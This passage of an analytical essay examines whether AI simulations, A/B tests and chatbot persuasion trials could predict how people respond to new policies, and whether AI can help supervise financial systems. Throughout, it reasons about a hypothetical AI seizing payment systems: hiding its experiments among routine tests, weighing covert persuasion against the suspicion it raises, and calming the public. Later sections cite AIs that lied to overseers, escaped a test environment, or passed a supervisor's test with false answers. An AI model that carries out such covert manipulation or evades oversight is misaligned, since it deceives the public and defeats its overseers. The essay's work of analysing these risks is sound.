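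Horton and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this can happen. Vafa and others trained a language model on New York taxi rides, written as sequences of turns. The model predicted routes between new pairs of intersections with high accuracy. But the map implied by its predictions left out some streets and invented others, and the model did much worse when the researchers introduced detours. Tests on ordinary rides had not revealed either problem. Horton and colleagues reply that models trained on broader material may have fewer such gaps, and that clear instructions reduce the need for an accurate internal map.

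The researchers applied the same idea to people, using a language model to simulate players in simple games where one player divides money between himself and someone else. They told some simulated players to care only about the total payoff, others to care about equality, and others to care about themselves, and chose a mix that matched human choices. They then used the same mix in two-stage games. In one, the first player can take a certain 500 points or let the second player decide whether he gets 800 or nothing, so even a selfish first player must guess what the second will do. The mix predicted human choices far better than a language model without such instructions.

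Manning and Horton took this further in 2025 by generating more than 880,000 new games, drawing 1,500 at random, and having people play them. Because nobody had played these games before, their results could not have leaked into the training data. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than standard game theory did. Giving the simulated players motives from economic theory improved the predictions, while giving them hobbies or favourite television programmes did little.

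This is the strongest evidence here for Horton's argument, because the rules were new. But as with the BART railway, the new situations combined familiar motives, and the researchers had human data from related games to calibrate the mix of motives. The players also knew the rules, whereas people facing a sudden seizure of their banks would not know them.

### Real households and real policies

The most demanding recent test, *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), contains 32 tasks built from six American surveys in which households report on their own lives. Fourteen concern responses to a policy, a shock or a hypothetical change, such as spending after the tax rebates of 2001 or the stimulus payments of 2008. The researchers gave 13 language models each household's characteristics, recent history and economic conditions, and asked what the household did next.

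The best language model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had 12.2% less error on numerical questions than a forecast that nothing would change. On the policy tasks, where the comparison forecast assumes no response to the policy, it had 13.6% less error. Much of the remaining error is probably variation between households that no model could predict. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method, reduced the numerical error by 19% across the benchmark when trained separately on each task.

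The trees therefore remain better where past responses are available. A planner considering something unprecedented has no such responses to train them on, but a language model can still make predictions. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model on the ordinary tasks and averaged 16 predictions for each household. More encouragingly for such a planner, its predictions also improved on the policy tasks, which they had left out of its training.

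To check for leakage, the researchers held back data released after 16 February 2026, later than the training data of most of the models. Accuracy was just as good on these data. But this check can't cover the 2001 rebates or the 2008 payments, and economists have written a great deal about how households spent both. The kinds of policy were also familiar, since American households had received tax cuts and unemployment benefits many times before.

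The models did worst at predicting people's own probability estimates, such as how likely they thought various rates of inflation were. None did better than assuming that each person would repeat their last answer. More than a quarter of the actual answers were exact repeats, and the models predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often than they did.

### Caricatures and uniform crowds

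A simulated population can be right on average and still leave out the people who determine an outcome. In a well-known survey, about 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. Horton and his co-authors asked GPT-4 this question with four different price rises and six political outlooks, and collected 100 answers for each combination. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical. Simulated left-wingers always judged the rise from $15 to $20 unfair.

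Suppose 5% of a bank's customers would withdraw everything at the first rumour. A simulation of a hundred identical customers who all stay calm would miss this group, even though its withdrawals could frighten everyone else. The average answer might be quite accurate for the first hour but useless after that.

Adding demographic details doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Horton and colleagues note that an instruction to answer as, for example, a 30-year-old man relies on the model having learned how age and sex affect behaviour in that situation. A model that hasn't learned this may produce a caricature.

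Most training text also records what people say, and economists have long trusted what people do more. Horton and colleagues answer that the internet also contains purchases, ratings and candid accounts of how people reached decisions. HouseholdBench partly supports them because many of its tasks concern spending and work, but it still relies on people's reports. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, however, concludes that simulated answers sometimes approximate human behaviour but are too unreliable to replace it.

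### Replaying the pandemic

Several researchers have tested language models on how people responded to COVID-19, which was much further from ordinary life than a survey or a tax rebate. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) simulates all 8.4 million residents of New York City and presents such simulations as a way to address the Lucas critique.

Because asking a language model about every resident each week would have cost too much, the researchers sorted residents into types by characteristics such as age, sex and income. They asked GPT-3.5 several times whether a person of each type would isolate at home and whether they would go to work. Each prompt described recent cases, the number of months since the pandemic began, and any stimulus payment. For example, if two out of three answers about isolating were yes, each resident of that type isolated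 with a probability of two thirds.

They fitted the simulation to data from December 2020 to April 2021 and forecast what came next. The table compares its average squared errors with those of two alternatives (lower is better).

| Simulated people | Error for unemployment | Error for infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million following fixed rules | 41 | 2,915 |
| 8.4 million, with GPT-3.5 answering for each type | 25 | 95 |
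| 300, with GPT-3.5 answering for each person | 57 | 4,312 |

The improvement for infections is large, but the baseline was weak, because the people following fixed rules made no decision to isolate. Rahmandad and colleagues had also greatly improved long-range forecasts of deaths by adding one formula for fear. The New York result is therefore stronger evidence for including people's reactions than for needing a language model to supply them. In a separate check on employment, the simulated changes correlated positively with the real ones in only three of the city's five boroughs.

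Leakage is also a serious concern. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on text from the pandemic, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that a model may contain information from after the simulated date. *EconAI* (2026) has the same problem. Researchers told simulated households about the American emergency declaration of March 2020, and simulated unemployment jumped and stayed high through 2021, much as it did in reality. But many written accounts describe what followed the declaration, so the match may reflect training data.

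Even with this advantage, language models don't always predict better than other methods. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, asked a Google model how ten invented residents of the United Arab Emirates would behave under different restrictions, then adjusted the answers to match phone data on people's movements. Averaged over six kinds of place, the error of the adjusted predictions was about 21% lower than that of gradient-boosted trees. That advantage came from workplaces, where the error was 8 points against 70 for the trees. Across the other five, the trees had the lower average error, at 25 points against 29. The language model did especially badly on time at home, trips to grocery shops and public transport. Koaik and colleagues attribute this to the role of routine in these activities, which the model missed because the simulated residents had no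 memory of the day before. The study tested predictions for only ten dates.

### Economies that can be solved again

Economists can instead solve a structural model again under the new rule. For a whole economy, they usually use a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) compares DSGE models with neural networks that learn an economy's movements from data.

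The argument begins with a proposition that we can write in Lucas's notation. Suppose a policy rule G affects the economy only through the action it produces:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), G(y(t), λ), e(t))

A model that has learned F separately can predict what happens under a new rule λ′ by putting the new action into F. A model that has fitted the whole right-hand side as one function will be wrong by the difference between

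F(y, G(y, λ′), e) and F(y, G(y, λ), e)

For example, suppose drivers use a tenth of a country's fuel reserve each month, and the government buys enough fuel to replace 5% of the reserve. A reserve of 100 falls to 95. A network trained on these totals learns that the reserve shrinks by 5% a month. If the government starts buying 20%, the network still predicts 95, but the reserve rises to 110. A model that keeps use and purchases separate correctly predicts 110. But to learn them separately from totals alone, it would need data from months when the government didn't buy 5%.

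Xu cautions that if drivers know about the new rule, they may stop hoarding, which would change their monthly use too. The forecaster then has to solve the drivers' problem again under the new rule, not just replace the government's action in the formula. Xu argues that no amount of data from the old regime can substitute for this step.

To measure the difference, Xu trained several networks on data from simulated economies under one policy, then changed the policy. The table gives errors relative to each variable's normal variation for a simple linear model and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. "One policy" means training on the old policy only, while "many policies" means training on the same amount of simulated data spread over a range of policies and unusually large shocks.

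| Policy that changed | Linear, one policy | Linear, many policies | Transformer, one policy | Transformer, many policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Interest-rate rule | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Unemployment benefit | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Carbon tax | 6.69 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |

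Under the old spending policy, errors had been between 0.004 and 0.08. The new interest-rate rule did little damage to the networks' accuracy because it steadied the economy, keeping it within the conditions they had been trained on. The other changes moved the economy outside those conditions.

The networks recovered only because their wider training data covered a range of policies that included the one in the test. Xu acknowledges this and treats the result as evidence of what a structural model can generate, not that networks can extrapolate. The simulated economy was also correct by definition. When Xu tested a simplified, linear version of the true model on very large shocks, its error was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a plain neural network. A structural model that is only roughly right can therefore predict less accurately than a learned model in the conditions where a planner would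 most want to use it.

### An economy with learned households

*Economic World Model* combines the two approaches. It uses surveys from 2014 to 2018 to train neural networks on how American households spend and work. The networks predict how much each household will change its previous choice, and standard economic equations link the households to firms, banks and the government.

Their predictions for 2020 to 2024 matched the actual distribution of household spending well, with a 94.9% overlap. They were much less accurate about changes in spending and hours worked, which matter more for judging a policy. The error was 0.88 for changes in spending and 0.94 for changes in hours, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the error from always predicting the average change. Among households whose income had fallen, the typical predicted cut in spending was more than twice the actual one.

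Starting from 2014, the full model did not predict the fall in output in 2020. The researchers then imposed a shock by reducing hours worked to 92% of what households had planned. Output and consumption fell, and both recovered the next year when the researchers lifted the limit. Output rose by 5.2%, close to the actual 6.1%, but consumption rose by only 3.1%, compared with an actual 8.5%. So the model could reproduce some of the pandemic's effects once the researchers supplied the drop in hours worked, but a planner would have needed to predict that drop.

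In counterfactual experiments, the researchers hold the household networks and the parameters of the economic equations fixed. A simulated household can still react to a higher tax bill, because its circumstances are inputs to the network. But the function that turns circumstances into choices is still the one fitted to the old data. People may treat a temporary tax cut differently from a permanent one, as Lucas's firms did, but the network can reflect this only if its inputs distinguish the two.

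*Economic World Model* compares its learned model with an older structural one by the economist Mark Gertler. In both, the government rapidly raises its debt to 180% of a year's output and later brings it back down. Both models predict more consumption and less investment at first, but output then rises by 0.1% in the learned model and falls by 0.5% in Gertler's. The paper acknowledges that no observed outcome can show which is right.

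A language model that used the learned economy to try out tax policies achieved up to 10.3% higher output by 2025 than one that chose policies directly. Both results were measured in that same learned economy, so the gain shows that the planner could optimise against its model of people, much as Kydland and Prescott's simulated government did. It does not show how actual households would respond.

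Simulations built directly on language models also have a fixed part, the model itself. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that because the model does not change, the agents can reason about new events but don't acquire lasting new skills or strategies. Real borrowers learned to game a lender's formula over several months, but a simulated borrower would have to work out the trick from what the model already contains.

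### Whether the record covers only ordinary times

Premise 1, that the response model comes from behaviour under the old rules, is only partly true of a language model. Its training text includes accounts of wars, bank runs and hyperinflations, as well as novels, emergency plans and economists' arguments about policies that no government adopted. In Xu's terms, this record resembles the wider training data, except that much of it describes regimes that existed. Horton is right that this gives a language model an advantage over an equation fitted to data from thirty calm years.

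But the record is a poor sample of how people behave in those conditions. Horton and colleagues note that people choose what to write and how to present themselves, and that developers then choose which text to use. People also tend to describe a panic after they know how it ended, and those who did nothing have less to write about. A model can learn from such accounts what people do in a bank run without learning what proportion of customers do it on the first morning. This would fit the survey experiments, where GPT-4 ranked effects well but exaggerated their size.

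A planner would also struggle to check the model where it matters most. Famous panics make poor tests because their outcomes are in the training text, and new ones are rare. Horton and colleagues accept that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in a new setting without a correct causal model. They advise testing simulated people against human data from related settings and expect the best results on subjects people write about often.

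Language models may do better at predicting how people would first explain a seizure of the payment systems. When cards stop working everywhere, people will draw on news reports, films and past outages to explain it, and the models have learned from the same material. An AI planning the seizure could probably get a good list of these explanations by running its simulation a thousand times. It would have much less basis for predicting which explanation most people would believe a few hours later, because that depends on what they hear from one another in the meantime.

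## Rapid trials on users and voters

A planner that doubts its simulation of the public can run experiments on real people. Websites do this constantly with randomised trials called A/B tests. The site shows a new version of a page to some randomly chosen visitors and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Because the choice is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. This avoids the confusion of causes that distorted the simple regression on stay-at-home orders. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that Microsoft typically ran more than 1,000 such tests a month. A/B testing is the method most likely to measure people's responses fast enough to correct a plan under way.

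### How many people a trial needs

Suppose half of a site's visitors press a button, and a planner wants to know whether new wording would raise that to 51%. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula, which for the usual settings is

people per group = 2 × p × (1 − p) × 2.8² ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the wording makes no difference, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80% power). With p at 0.505 and d at 0.01, each group needs about 39,000 people.

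A large platform can find them quickly. On one day in November 2010, 61 million American adults opened Facebook. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to fill both groups at that rate, if the traffic were spread evenly over the day.

| Change from a 50% rate | People per group | Time to fill both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 4 seconds |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 2 minutes |
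| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 3 hours |
| 0.01 points | 390 million | Impossible, as this exceeds the US population |

The formula assumes that every observation is independent. If a test counts visits and the same people visit repeatedly, it needs more data. Zhou and his co-authors describe a test that would have run for one week under the standard formula but needed four.

The planner must also wait for the outcome. A click arrives within seconds, but a vote, a withdrawal or a change of mind can take much longer.

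### Facebook and the vote

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial on 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Nearly all of them saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. About 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no reminder.

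The reminder with a few small photographs raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without them had no measurable effect. Few theories of voting would have predicted this difference, but it could be measured with a trial in one election.

Even so, the measurement was less precise than one would expect from the number of users. Only 1% of users saw nothing, and the researchers could match only about a tenth of users to public voting records. The standard error they report implies that a trial like this has 80% power only for effects of about half a percentage point or more.

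Facebook repeated the trial at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among those assigned to see messages and 73.91% among those who were not, a difference that could have been due to chance. After adjusting for who had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.24 percentage points, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

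### Persuasion by chatbot

Chatbots can now change opinions by far more than this. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The figure for elite debaters, four of them world champions, was 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the policies, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

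The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they improved by one point, which could have been chance. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from volume, since it normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and only about 12 under these limits. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

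An AI could learn a lot from such trials about how to win an argument, and unlike the debaters, it could act on what it learned. But the participants had agreed to argue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people instead use a chatbot for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to keep these arguments to a sentence or two and make them only when they fit naturally into the conversation. Other participants used the ordinary version throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

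The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by one point, which was within the margin of error. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect from the covert argument, 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

A pilot overestimated how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. The researchers replayed 100 opening messages from earlier conversations, and the chatbot raised the subject in 30% of them when arguing for basic income and 23% when arguing against it. In actual use, it did so in about 3.4% of conversations. One possible reason is that participants in the earlier conversations were doing paid tasks, some of them about the economy.

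Velez and his co-authors had expected nearly every participant in the covert group to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% had encountered it. The researchers successfully corrected their plan while it was under way, and this took only a few weeks because they could count the conversations.

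They could not correct the weak effect in the same way. The participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

It is hard for an outsider to recruit enough people to measure such a weak effect precisely. The researchers emailed nearly five million voters to find their participants. Judging by their margin of error, they would have needed roughly 37,000 people to detect a one-point change reliably. A company that owns a popular chatbot already has that many users.

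### Effects that fade or grow

A rapid trial measures people's immediate response, which may not last. Hackenburg and his co-authors surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate trial, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI tried to persuade them than when professional canvassers did. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

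The researchers cancelled such a follow-up for the covert chatbot because the effect they found was so small. They did follow up an earlier test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. About 60% of the effect in that earlier test remained after three weeks.

Sometimes people's first response is a misunderstanding. In one test, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com, its email site, with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it by 27%. Sadeghi and colleagues think confused users kept pressing the button in the hope of reaching their email, and may have tried its neighbour to see whether that still worked. The increase shrank rapidly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying people.

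Engineers call a response that fades in this way a novelty effect. The opposite, a primacy effect, grows as people get used to a feature. Both can mislead a planner who looks only at the average so far. Suppose a change adds eight clicks per hundred visitors on the first day, and the effect halves every day. By the seventh day it adds about 0.1 clicks per hundred visitors, but the average for the week is still more than two per hundred.

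Longer tests help, but *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) presents evidence that short tests can also reliably estimate lasting effects. Such methods work best when behaviour changes gradually, as when people learn where a button leads.

Some plans would work even if a message's effect faded. For example, an AI that needed people to stay calm for one afternoon could use a message that stopped working by the weekend.

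### From a few people to everyone

The Facebook reminder also affected people who never saw it. Bond and his co-authors estimated that in 2010 it brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. In 2012, the estimates were 90,000 directly and 180,000 through friends. A trial that compared only people who saw the message with people who did not would have missed most of the extra votes in both years, and would have found less than a fifth of them in 2010.

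In other cases a trial overstates a programme's benefits. In a study published in 2013, the economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues examined a French programme that helped young, educated jobseekers find work. They randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help in each area, from none to all. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain came at the expense of jobseekers who were not offered it, especially where work was scarce. The gains did not last, and the programme as a whole seemed to achieve very little.

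Suppose twenty people apply for ten jobs, and a programme coaches half of them. Seven of the coached applicants get jobs, and so do three of the others. A researcher running an ordinary trial would conclude that coaching raises the chance of getting a job from 30% to 70%. But if the programme coached all twenty, there would still be only ten jobs, and each person's chance would be 50%, the same as with no coaching.

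The French design can reveal such equilibrium effects, but it shrinks the sample because it compares areas instead of individuals. A platform with 61 million users covers far fewer towns. People also talk across town boundaries, and *The Power of A/B Testing under Interference* (2017) proves that such influence between participants affects how well a test can detect an effect.

A bank could text a thousand customers that their savings are safe, and the trial might show that the message calms them. If every customer of every bank received that message within the same hour, many would ask one another what had gone wrong.

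### The same contract from a different employer

People also respond to who is behind an action. Tessa Bold and colleagues studied a Kenyan programme that hired extra primary-school teachers on fixed-term contracts. An international charity ran it in some schools and the government ran it in others, assigned at random. Test scores rose only where the charity ran the programme, even though the contracts were identical.

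Differences between the teachers explained little of this. Bold and her co-authors pointed to political and bureaucratic opposition, which delayed the government's version and led people to interpret the same contract differently. The firms in Lucas's example likewise judged a tax credit by how long they expected it to last.

This is a serious problem for an AI that tests messages through someone else's trusted service. The people in Hackenburg's trials did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but whichever it was had not just taken control of their money. A trial conducted in a bank's name measures the effect of people's trust in the bank along with the effect of the words. After a seizure, people would have reason to doubt the sender of the same words.

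### Users who train the algorithm

Online tests rely on behaviour such as clicks and "likes", and people adjust this behaviour if they think an algorithm is learning from it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They told some participants that the algorithm would give extra weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give extra weight to how long they listened to each song. The player actually chose all the songs at random.

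In a five-minute session, participants in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and those in the second 6.4. The second group used likes and dislikes less than people who had received no explanation, although nobody had mentioned these buttons to them. They seem to have concluded that the buttons no longer mattered. The researchers also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people used the buttons more and skipped through songs faster, apparently to teach the algorithm their taste.

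In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real services. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers and its results varied. One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated so they would hear more by the same band. Another liked things at random on YouTube to be "purposefully unpredictable".

Unlike the borrowers who gamed lending apps to defeat a formula, many of these listeners were trying to help one, but their behaviour could still mislead a planner. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might receive more likes because its suggestions are worse and users are trying to steer it elsewhere. The planner would then count the likes accurately but misunderstand why users gave them.

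The experiment also directly demonstrates Lucas's point. Everyone's songs came from the same random process, but people behaved differently because they held different beliefs about the rules. However, the stakes were low, and the researchers had told participants what to believe. Real users have to guess how an algorithm works, and may guess wrong.

### What each trial gives away

A planner that can run trials has to decide when to stop. Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploring (trying actions to learn from them) and exploiting (taking the action that looks best so far). Exploring on a website does little harm beyond showing some visitors a worse page, but a central bank that experiments can unsettle a whole economy. If the planner has hostile aims, each trial may also alert the people it is meant to study.

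If each trial has a 2% chance of alerting someone who could stop the plan, the chance that no such person has noticed after ten trials is 82%. To halve the remaining error in its estimates, the planner needs four times as much data, or forty trials, and the chance falls to 45%.

Gentler trials do not necessarily help, because smaller effects require larger samples. By a rule of thumb from Zhou and colleagues, a trial needs about 120 people per group to detect an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, like that of the open conversation about basic income, and nearly 14,000 per group to detect the covert effect of 0.034.

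Users of the covert chatbot were also more likely than users of the ordinary version to agree that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations. For the open conversation, the difference was 1.55. The covert method therefore aroused about a twelfth as much suspicion per person, but a trial of it would need more than a hundred times as many people. If suspicion adds up across people, the covert trial would arouse about nine times as much in total as the open one.

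That assumption is crude, because mild doubts in thousands of people may matter less than one person's certainty. The doubts in this study also had little immediate effect. Participants trusted the covert chatbot about as much as the ordinary one and used it about as often, though they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They also knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive material. But Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could find it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change.

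An AI that already ran a large website could hide some of its experiments among the thousand or so legitimate ones run there each month. A bank's app could try two wordings of an apology for a declined card without anyone thinking it odd, and the AI could learn within minutes which one kept more customers from phoning the bank. That test would go unnoticed only because declined cards are ordinary. A trial that told customers an unknown actor now controlled their accounts would teach the AI far more about how people would respond to a seizure, but the first few people to receive the message would probably call the bank, the police or a newspaper.

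## An AI set to supervise the financial system

A supervisor can't experiment with financial crises, so to learn how banks would behave in one, it can study past crises or ask the banks. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, considered how an AI would do this job, and the first obstacle they raised was the Lucas critique. Daníelsson and Uthemann have since proposed that the supervisor's AI should question the banks' AIs directly. The supervisor would then re-estimate how banks respond to a policy before adopting it.

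### One bank or all of them

Supervisors check, among other things, that each firm manages its risks, follows the rules and treats customers honestly. Daníelsson and colleagues think AI suits this work. Fraud checks, for example, involve many similar decisions under written rules, and a single mistake does little harm. Preventing a system-wide crisis is much harder. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a talk to the European Systemic Risk Board, Daníelsson (2023) graded supervisors' tasks, some of which appear below.

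| Task | Data | How far the rules can change | Objectives | Harm from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks and consumer protection | Ample | Very little | Clear | Small |
| Risk management in single firms | Ample | Very little | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank | Rare | Fully | Complex | Severe |
| Global crisis | Very rare or none | Fully | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

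A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suffers a systemic crisis one year in 43. Over 43 years, forty such countries would have about forty crisis years, but many of those years would belong to the same few international crises. Each crisis also happened under a particular set of policies, which banks and authorities then changed because of what they had learned. The record therefore describes regimes that have ended, as did the data economists used when they kept refitting the Phillips curve.

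It also leaves out the crises that supervisors prevented. Supervisors guard against the dangers they recognise, so crises tend to start elsewhere. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities.

One financial crisis can change how people behave in the next. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the authorities protected its depositors as if the bank were systemically important, although they had not classified it as such (Danielsson, 2026, *The global financial system in 2026*). Depositors at similar banks now have some reason to expect the same treatment, so a model fitted to earlier bank runs might overestimate how quickly they would withdraw their money.

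Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, describes neural networks as reduced-form models that need policy experiments in their training data. For an untried policy, an AI would need a structural model instead. Daníelsson and colleagues considered this a serious difficulty in 2022 because the AI would have to handle economic theory, but the difficulty is now much smaller. Danielsson mentions that a DeepSeek model took 12 seconds to build its own economic model of how 25% American tariffs would affect Canada. It estimated a 4% fall in output, within a range of 1% to 8%, compared with the Bank of Canada's figure of 6%. But a structural model of a crisis also has to specify what banks believe about one another and about the supervisor, and those beliefs are not in the data.

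### Reactions that nobody has seen

Economists call the rule for how a firm or authority responds to events its *reaction function*. Danielsson said in 2023 that most reaction functions are "hidden until we encounter stress". He argues that banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other one. At that rate, twenty years of trading would include about five days when survival came first.

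Suppose a bank can either run, by selling assets and withdrawing its money from other firms, or stay. If it stays and a crisis follows, it loses nine times as much as it would by running needlessly. It should therefore run once it thinks a crisis is more than 10% likely. On days when it puts the probability at 1%, 5% or 9%, it stays, so its record looks like that of a bank that would never run. More calm days would not reveal the threshold, as at Fort Knox.

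The 2008 crisis shows how badly a forecast based on ordinary losses could fail, because a model that measured danger by the size of the loss would have rated the 1987 stock market crash as worse. Subprime mortgages, which are home loans to riskier borrowers, were worth less than $1.2 trillion in total. If half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money, the loss would have been under $300 billion. Daníelsson and colleagues call that scenario extreme and note that actual losses were much smaller. American shareholders lost about $600 billion on a single day in October 1987, with practically no effect on the rest of the economy.

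The mortgage losses did so much damage because they exposed links between firms that nobody had seen. Banks had packaged the mortgages into securities and kept the safest and riskiest slices, which their risk models handled poorly. Supervisors recognised the importance of those holdings only afterwards. Nobody had collected all the relevant data, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the data that existed. New regulations followed over the next decade.

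Human supervisors missed the danger too, and Danielsson and Uthemann accept that people struggle with this task. Their case for keeping people in charge rests more on how people can respond after the surprise. Ministers, central bankers and firms can meet, share what they know, and change their aims or even the law. In 1992, for instance, the Swedish central bank thought of separating a failing bank's good assets from its bad ones. An AI with fixed objectives might not look for such a solution. This argument is conceptual, and the three economists did not test an AI supervisor against a human one.

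### Putting the question to the banks' machines

*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes linking the authority's AI to those of private firms. The authority would describe a fall in prices or a change of policy, and each firm's AI would reply with what it would do. The authority would work out the combined effect, describe the new situation and ask again. It could then look for tipping points without seeing the firms' confidential data.

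A simple example shows why the authority has to repeat the question. Suppose there are ten banks. The first sells if prices fall by 6%, the second if they fall by 7%, and so on up to 15%, and each sale pushes prices down by another point. Nobody sells after a 5% fall, but after a 6% fall the first bank sells, which makes the fall 7%, so the second sells too, and so on until all ten have sold and prices are down 16%. If the authority asked only about a 6% fall, it would find the first seller but miss the other nine, which it would find by asking again after each reply. A small trial on one bank would also miss this equilibrium effect.

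In a 2025 article published by the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann say the links are technically straightforward. They suggest building on a 2024 Bank of England exercise in which participants could change their strategies as simulated conditions evolved. But supervision still relies on PDF reports, database dumps, inspections and conversations, according to Danielsson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

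### Whether the answers would be true

In the ten-bank example, suppose the second bank's AI replies that it would sell only after a 9% fall, when it would actually sell after a 7% fall. Even if the other nine answers were true, the authority would conclude that only one bank would sell and the fall would stop at 7%, so it would miss the crisis.

A bank could have good reason to give that answer, since admitting that it would sell early might bring stricter rules, and selling before other banks is valuable. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura, the slowest, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

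The AI might also mislead the authority without the bank telling it to. Danielsson cites an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI, told to make profits and obey securities law, traded on inside information and lied about it to its overseers. He also describes a July 2026 test of hacking ability in which two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers. An AI that can recognise a supervisor's question as a test may give whatever answer will pass.

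The proposal is in tension with a point Danielsson himself makes in *AI and stability*. Firms ask candidates for senior jobs how they would react in hypothetical cases, but he writes that we cannot do this with AI because it explains its decisions poorly. The links could partly avoid this problem if the authority ran the bank's actual system on simulated market data and recorded what the system did. The authority would then need no explanation, but the bank would have to supply the same software, instructions and data that it uses for real trades. The simulation would also have to be realistic enough that the system could not tell it from a real market.

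Even honest answers can mislead if the authority and the firms rely on models with the same gaps. Danielsson expects most authorities to use the same few AI models as the firms they supervise, though the Bank of Korea runs its own platform on a domestic model. If none of these models detects a danger, the authority may take their agreement as evidence that there is none.

### Whether they would hold under stress

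A simulation in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such questioning could find. Two kinds of AI investor decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. One kind used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results, and the other consisted of large language models. According to the European Central Bank (ECB), which published the research, all the Q-learning investors withdrew even when the economic fundamentals were strong. The language models never withdrew when fundamentals were strong, but were unpredictable when fundamentals were middling, because their decisions depended on their predictions of what other investors would do.

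These results only partly support Danielsson and Uthemann, who expect AIs to quickly reach the same decision, so that all run or all stay. The results also suggest that a supervisor would get clear answers when the outcome is fairly obvious, but uncertain ones in a crisis where either outcome is plausible.

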